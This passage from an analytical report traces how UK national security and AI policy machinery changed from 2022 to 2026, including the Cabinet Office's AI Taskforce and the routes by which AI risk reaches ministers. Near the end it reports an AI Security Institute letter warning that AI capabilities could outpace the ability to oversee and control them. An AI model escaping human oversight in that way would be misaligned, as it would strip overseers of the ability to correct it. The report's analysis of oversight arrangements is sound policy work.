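On 15 August 2022, in the last weeks of Johnson's government, Kit Malthouse, the minister responsible for resilience, announced the division of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the emergency planning arm of the National Security Secretariat. The Emergency Planning College's *Changes to crisis management and resilience planning arrangements* describes how its responsibilities were divided. A new COBR Unit stayed in the National Security Secretariat and led the response to acute emergencies at home and abroad, whether or not they were deliberate. A resilience team in the Cabinet Office's new Planning and Analysis Secretariat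 took over long-term strategy, the legal framework, preparation for the most serious risks and the process for assessing them.

By December the UK government was calling the second half the Resilience Directorate. It had five teams and also ran the Emergency Planning College, according to a later Cabinet Office answer. The crisis side had more continuity. The COBR Unit's director told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that he had headed the Civil Contingencies Secretariat since October 2020 and moved to the new post in July 2022.

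The new resilience team did not take over cyber security, unlike the one the Conservatives had planned in opposition. According to the 2025 guide, the secretariat leads the national cyber strategy, co-ordinates the response to major cyber incidents, prepares for chemical, biological and radiological risks, and runs COBR.

The split made sense because officials who manage emergencies have little time to think about the next decade, as Lord West had argued in 2016, and a separate team could protect that time. But it moved the people who assessed risks out of the secretariat that drafted the National Security Council's agenda. No central body had taken charge of the risk of a pandemic even when the two groups were together, and separating them made it easier for a risk to be neglected again, unless the resilience committee took up those that the Council did not. A later government reversed the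 split, and by January 2026 the two halves were back together in a COBR Directorate, with one director responsible for every phase of crisis management, as Parallel Parliament's *Emergencies* (2026) records.

### Investment screening comes to the Cabinet Office

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 created a legal basis for vetting investments such as Hinkley Point C. Companies notified the government of certain deals, and a unit in the business department examined the notifications. The business secretary decided whether to intervene to protect national security.

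Sunak moved both as part of the changes of 7 February 2023. *Cabinet Office assumes responsibility for National Security and Investment policy*, a note by the law firm Burges Salmon, names the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior Cabinet Office minister, as the new decision maker. *Operation of the National Security and Investment Act 2021*, an agreement between the Cabinet Office and the competition regulator, the CMA, confirms the transfer of the Investment Security Unit. By 2025 the official guide listed investment screening as one of the secretariat's responsibilities.

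This dealt in an unexpected way with the joint committee's complaint about the business secretary's lost seat on the National Security Council. Sunak gave the powers over investment to Oliver Dowden, who already had a seat, instead of restoring the business secretary's. By the end of 2023 Dowden was also deputy prime minister, deputy chair of the Council and chair of its committees on economic security and resilience.

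Screening differed from the secretariat's work of chasing departments because it involved a flow of individual cases, each ending in a minister's decision with legal force. Parliament also had set arrangements for scrutinising these cases. According to the House of Commons' *Investment Security Unit* (2023), the committee responsible could ask for a private memorandum on a particular deal, and its chair could request a briefing on more sensitive material.

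Investment screening could identify a risky technology when someone tried to buy into the company that made it. It was of little use when the danger came from what the company was building under its existing owners, which was the main worry about advanced AI in 2023.

### Frontier AI in 2023

"Frontier AI" was the government's term for the most capable general-purpose models. In June 2023 Sunak said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of AI safety regulation and proposed an international summit, which met at Bletchley Park that November.

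The prime minister took advice on AI from people he or the technology secretary had recruited for the purpose. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired a £100 million taskforce and reported directly to both, according to UKTN (2023). Henry de Zoete was the prime minister's adviser on AI until July 2024. The Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete* credits him with leading Britain's approach, including the summit and the creation of the AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The institute was part of the technology department, not the secretariat.

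In August the government chose Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black to lead preparations for the summit, as Reuters' *Britain appoints tech expert, diplomat to spearhead its AI summit* (2023) reported. Clifford ran an investment firm and chaired a public agency for high-risk research. Black, a former deputy national security adviser, had also been the prime minister's "sherpa", or lead negotiator, for the G7 and G20 summits. Their job was to bring together governments, AI companies and experts.

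Black was a personal link between the summit and the national security system. He was a fellow at Oxford when the government appointed him, and Edgar described both men as joining the technology department. The Aspen Security Forum's *Jonathan Black* gives his role as the prime minister's representative for the summit and lists him as a deputy national security adviser again afterwards. His experience in the secretariat probably helped in negotiations with other governments, but it does not show that the secretariat was running the policy.

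The secretariat's own role in AI is thinly documented. Its entry in the 2025 guide covers nuclear deterrence, cyber, investment and crisis response, but lists no AI function. Other parts of the system had a defined interest. The Joint Intelligence Organisation assessed emerging technology, and the Government Office for Science worked with security officials on assessments of other countries' capabilities for the Council and the Joint Intelligence Committee. The secretariat may well have worked on AI through the Council, where the technology secretary had a seat, but the most visible work on AI happened elsewhere.

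The subject itself was certainly national security. Matt Warman, a former digital minister, told PoliticsHome that the agreement between governments and companies on the summit's second day was "all abou[t] national security" and went much deeper than the rest. He partly credited Clifford and Hogarth with getting the companies to attend.

Frontier AI quickly became a priority at the top of government, but this shows little about how officials usually bring an issue to ministers, because the prime minister was already interested. He could appoint a taskforce and an adviser without waiting for the subject to reach the Council's agenda. An official worried about a technology that attracted less attention would still have needed a department to sponsor the issue.

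### Specialists or a single line of responsibility

Vallance made the best case for the new bodies when he told peers there had been "nowhere in government where this joined up". Backing or containing a technology could involve research money, regulation, government purchasing and security rules, which different departments handled. The secretariat could bring those departments together, but its staff were mostly co-ordinators. In 2023 the government needed people who understood how AI companies worked and could talk to them as equals, and it found them faster by recruiting from outside.

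The arrangement was fragile because it had been set up so quickly. The week after the summit, Clifford told a House of Commons committee that he had only been there for the summit and that Friday was his last day. The institute was somewhat more permanent, but testing a model does not settle who in government must act on a bad result. On the day Clifford and Black were appointed, Akin's *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023) had listed who in government was in charge of the event as an open question.

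RUSI's *The UK as a ‘Global Science Superpower’* had warned at the outset that the technology council and its office might promise plenty and deliver little. The Lords committee feared that they would blur accountability, and one of its members, Lord Krebs, thought Britain might become "a bureaucracy superpower". The council met three times in a little over a year and was then abolished, which suggests that the more immediate problem was that it was hardly used. A prime minister could neglect a specialist council as easily as Johnson had neglected the National Security Council, and the specialist council had fewer defenders when a successor wanted fewer committees.

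The better-supported worry concerns the boundaries between bodies. By the end of 2023, one set of officials assessed risks, another prepared the Council's agenda and a third tested AI models, while the prime minister's own adviser led on policy. Each had a sensible job, but a danger that fell between their remits would be dealt with only if someone noticed it and the right minister asked about it. In July 2026, Chatham House's *Can a Burnham government make Britain a global leader in science* still put replacing "fragmented technology policymaking" first among the next government's tasks.

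## Changes under Starmer and Burnham, 2024 to 2026

Keir Starmer became prime minister in July 2024, and that November he announced that Jonathan Powell would succeed Tim Barrow as National Security Adviser. Powell, a former diplomat, had been Tony Blair's chief of staff for ten years. He took over in December as a special adviser, the first political appointee to do the job.

### An adviser who does not run the staff

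Powell is a special adviser and so cannot manage civil servants, which meant Starmer could not give him all of the previous national security advisers' job. The Institute for Government explains that they served as secretary to the Council, whereas Powell only attends it. He reports to the prime minister, while the agency heads and the deputy national security advisers report to the Cabinet Secretary.

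One of the deputies, the Executive Deputy National Security Adviser, took over the running of the secretariat. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, described the arrangement in a written answer to Parliament on 17 November 2025. All the deputies act as secretaries to the Council, but the Executive Deputy also manages the secretariat's headcount, finances and compliance, and sits on the Cabinet Office's executive committee.

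Official documents differ on who leads the secretariat. The 2025 guide from the College for National Security describes it as "led by" the National Security Adviser. In March 2026, the secretariat's *About us* page on the government website named Matthew Collins, the Executive Deputy, as head and called Powell the principal adviser to the prime minister and Cabinet. The web page is more reliable because it is consistent with both Jarvis's answer and the rule about managing civil servants. The guide's wording may be left over from Barrow's time.

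Collins is therefore the most recent head the government has named, but was named four months before Andy Burnham replaced Starmer. Powell has kept his post under Burnham, who backed him in October 2026, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Burnham backs national security adviser amid row over wife’s Palestine Action post* (2026).

The separation partly addresses Devanny's worry about the demands on Sedwill's time, since Powell has no organisation to manage. But he also has no staff of his own, so if he wanted more people working on a neglected danger, he would presumably have to persuade Collins or the Cabinet Secretary.

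### Powell and Parliament

The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy had questioned Lyall Grant, Sedwill and Lovegrove in public, and it disagreed with the government over whether Powell should also appear in public. On 14 July 2025 a minister, the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, took the committee's questions on that year's National Security Strategy. Powell was to appear later with Collins in a private session.

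The constitutional argument for this is that ministers answer to Parliament for their special advisers. However, the Institute for Government points out that ministers also answer for civil servants, and senior civil servants still appear before committees to explain their work. The principle would have excused Sedwill as much as Powell. Secrecy is no better a reason, since earlier advisers handled the same sort of material. A private session lets the committee test Powell's advice, but the public cannot judge his answers.

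The July hearing also left a mistake on the record about who chairs NSC (Officials). Collins (2025) wrote to Matt Western, the committee's chair, on 13 August to clarify that Powell did chair some of these meetings. Collins or another deputy acted as secretary, to comply with the code of conduct for special advisers. Three months later, Jarvis said in his answer that the deputies chaired them. Both accounts can be true if the chair changes with the subject, but neither man explained how Powell and the deputies divided the meetings. The choice of chair has some importance because these officials can decide that a matter need not go to ministers, and a political appointee now sometimes leads their discussions.

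### The three deputies

Jarvis listed three deputies, covering:

- international affairs
- international economics and global issues
- defence, intelligence and security, a portfolio the Executive Deputy held as well

In 2010 one deputy covered defence and foreign affairs, and the other covered intelligence, security and resilience. Defence has since moved into the same portfolio as intelligence. International economics, which Cameron left to a different secretariat, now has its own deputy. Resilience no longer appears in any deputy's title, though the secretariat still runs COBR. Technology, which McCosh covered from 2021, no longer appears either.

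An official worried about AI would therefore have to work out which deputy to approach. The deputy for defence, intelligence and security would probably handle an AI-enabled attack on government computers, and the deputy for global issues would probably handle a proposed treaty on AI. Neither is clearly responsible if a laboratory loses control of its own model.

A failed spying case showed that a deputy could also have to speak for the government in court. In September 2025 prosecutors dropped charges against two men accused of passing information to China, which both denied. Collins, who was to have been a witness, had written three statements for the prosecution, the first while Sunak was prime minister. Stephen Parkinson, the Director of Public Prosecutions, said that none of them stated that China had been a threat to national security at the time of the alleged offences. Starmer argued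 that Collins could only describe the policy of the government then in office. Inside government, a deputy can leave such a judgement to the Joint Intelligence Committee or to ministers, but here Collins had to put it in writing under his own name, and the prosecution depended on his wording.

As well as co-ordinating, the secretariat leads the cyber strategy, supports the technology council, sets policy on the nuclear deterrent and represents the prime minister in G7 and G20 business, according to the College for National Security. It also leads the cyber and technology part of the UK Integrated Security Fund, which was worth £1 billion in total that year, so it can help to pay for what ministers decide on cyber security.

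### Burnham's reorganisation

Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and quickly reorganised the centre of government. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet of 22 July, announced an Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which would house No 10, a new "No.10 North" for regional growth, and the core Cabinet Office functions that serve the prime minister and Cabinet. Burnham also divided the work of the technology department that Sunak had created among other departments, abolishing it. The Cabinet Office took over responsibility for AI strategy, public-sector use of AI and the AI Security Institute.

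Burnham moved the Investment Security Unit out of the Cabinet Office, where Sunak had put it in 2023, and into the renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. This was one of several moves meant to shrink the centre of government. The unit's staff would now work beside people who know the industries concerned, but further from the officials who prepare the Council's agenda. This strengthens the joint committee's 2021 argument that the business secretary should sit on the Council.

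The fact sheet does not mention the secretariat. The Cabinet Office's *National Security and Intelligence* page still placed it in that department in June 2026, and it is not among the functions that Burnham moved elsewhere. It is probably in the new Office, because it closely fits the description of that Office as home to the functions that serve the prime minister and Cabinet, but this is an inference. The government has also named both the Office and the Cabinet Office as the AI Security Institute's new home, so the division between the two is unclear.

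### The AI Taskforce

The new Office's AI Taskforce directs the government's AI strategy. Patrick Vallance, who had headed Johnson's technology office, became its chair. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) describes the model as the pandemic Vaccines Taskforce, which had authority to act and a clear line to the prime minister.

The reporting line is less clear than that comparison suggests. Vallance reports directly to Burnham, but the Taskforce reports to Antonia Romeo, the Cabinet Secretary, and to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, who attends Cabinet. Under the same announcement, Narayan leads the Taskforce, which is based with Louise Haigh, the First Secretary of State. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that in August the government also put a civil servant, Ollie Ilott, in charge of it at director-general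 level. Someone with a warning about AI could take it to any of these people, but it is less clear which of them must act on it.

The Taskforce's original remit was to improve public services and spread prosperity. Narayan also spoke of securing the country, but the stated aims did not include finding dangers. The government partly made up for this in September by giving it a security adviser, Jade Leung.

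Romeo's position may matter more than the Taskforce's. If the arrangements made for Powell still hold, she manages the heads of the intelligence agencies and the deputy national security advisers as Cabinet Secretary, and the Taskforce now reports to her too, so she oversees both security and AI officials. Sedwill had similarly broad responsibilities, but unlike Romeo he was also the prime minister's national security adviser.

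### Routes to ministers

By December 2026 information about an AI risk could reach ministers by at least five routes. Only some of the links in those routes are on the public record, and the rest are reasonable guesses.

| Route | Documented | Inferred or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The secretariat and the Council | The secretariat co-ordinates the Council's agenda and leads on cyber strategy | Whether it regularly raises AI risks other than cyber attack |
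| Intelligence assessment | Analysts cover emerging technology and write for the prime minister | Whether they assess dangers from AI companies' own models |
| AI Taskforce | Vallance reports to the prime minister, and Narayan attends Cabinet | Whether it passes on dangers as readily as opportunities |
| The prime minister's AI adviser | Leung held the post until the end of September 2026 | Whether a successor will have her ties to the institute |
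| Direct advice from the AI Security Institute | Its directors wrote to Burnham on 29 November 2026 | Whether they can do so whenever they choose |

The intelligence analysts have the clearest duty to raise a subject that nobody has asked about. According to the secretariat's web page, the Joint Intelligence Organisation must give early warning of direct and indirect threats. Besides the assessments that go to the Joint Intelligence Committee, it issues shorter ones that the committee does not consider, and it prepares a daily intelligence summary for the prime minister and other ministers. A warning could therefore reach Burnham without waiting for a place on the Council's agenda. However, much of the evidence about advanced AI comes from technical tests and from inside companies, where the analysts may have no particular advantage.

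The AI Security Institute does have that kind of evidence, and ministers were using it before the reorganisation. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model from general release because it was so skilled at finding flaws in software. The institute tested the model and found it "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model, according to the law firm Wiggin's *Government publishes open letter to businesses*. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, and Jarvis cited the finding when they wrote to business leaders that month. In *AI cyber threats* (2026), they warned that AI models were becoming able to do work that had previously needed rare expertise. Kendall's department housed the institute. Jarvis may have heard about the finding through the secretariat, which led on cyber strategy, but that is a guess.

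This route works only if companies let the institute test their models, since officials otherwise have no results to pass on. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham about the report in the Commons, and the prime minister acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI (AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*).

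Leung had been the institute's most direct human link to No 10, as both the prime minister's AI adviser and the institute's chief technology officer. She gave up both full-time posts at the end of September for personal reasons, but stayed on as the institute's vice-chair and as security adviser to the Taskforce. The government promised a new adviser "in due course" (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

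Burnham was still looking for an AI adviser on 22 October, and no appointment had been reported by early December. The adviser would cover graduate jobs, AI in public services and frontier AI, according to a Guardian report relayed in EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026). With such a wide brief, the adviser may have less time for safety than Leung had. They may also lack Leung's second job at the institute, which would keep them close to its tests.

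### The letter of 29 November

Two months after Leung stepped back, the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham themselves. De Zoete had been Sunak's adviser on AI. No 10 published their four-page letter, dated 29 November, on 30 November (AI Security Institute, 2026). That afternoon Burnham read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of Commons select committees. Liam Byrne, one of the chairs, posted the transcript.

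*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces passages from *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, in which de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) told the prime minister that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was speeding up development. They did not know how far it would go, or whether AI could eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement. They concluded that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but called this conclusion highly uncertain. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they also saw "significant limitations" in current safety techniques and no reliable evidence that these would be adequate for much more capable systems.

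The Straits Times also attributes to the letter the view that AI improving itself without people had come "a lot closer in recent months". In Byrne's transcript, Burnham says those words himself after he finishes reading the passage. The directors may have written something similar, but the passages Burnham read out were more guarded than his comment.

The letter probably gave Burnham an authoritative text for a position he was already moving towards. He had said in September that AI would be at the top of the agenda when Britain chaired the G20 in 2027, and he spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter arrived. He told the committee that he had taken "considerable advice" and that his statement drew on talks with the institute, AI companies and other leaders. The secretariat may have contributed some of the advice, since G20 business is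 part of its work, but its role is not on the record.

Burnham responded publicly later on 30 November with a two-page letter, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026). He also announced an AI Cabinet committee, which he will chair. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the committee will deal with both the opportunities of AI and its safe management. This gives ministers a regular forum for AI risk for the first time, so the subject will not have to compete with Ukraine or China for one of the Council's slots. The announcement does not specify which officials will draft the agenda. The secretariat could lose track of the subject if the Taskforce does it, but would need technical help from the institute to do it itself.

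Publishing the letter also let MPs see advice to a prime minister, which is unusual. Access to the institute had been harder to get earlier in the year. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete on 7 September that it had asked for a meeting in July and had received no definite reply until that week.

Cyber security remained the most developed part of the system. In late November a cyber attack forced Department for Work and Pensions services offline, and Burnham told MPs that more AI-assisted attacks had been reported that month than in the previous six months combined. He asked Romeo, not Powell or Collins, to commission a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. The government is due to publish a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December 2026. The secretariat leads the existing cyber strategy, so it has probably had a large part in preparing the plan, but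 the announcement does not name the team responsible.
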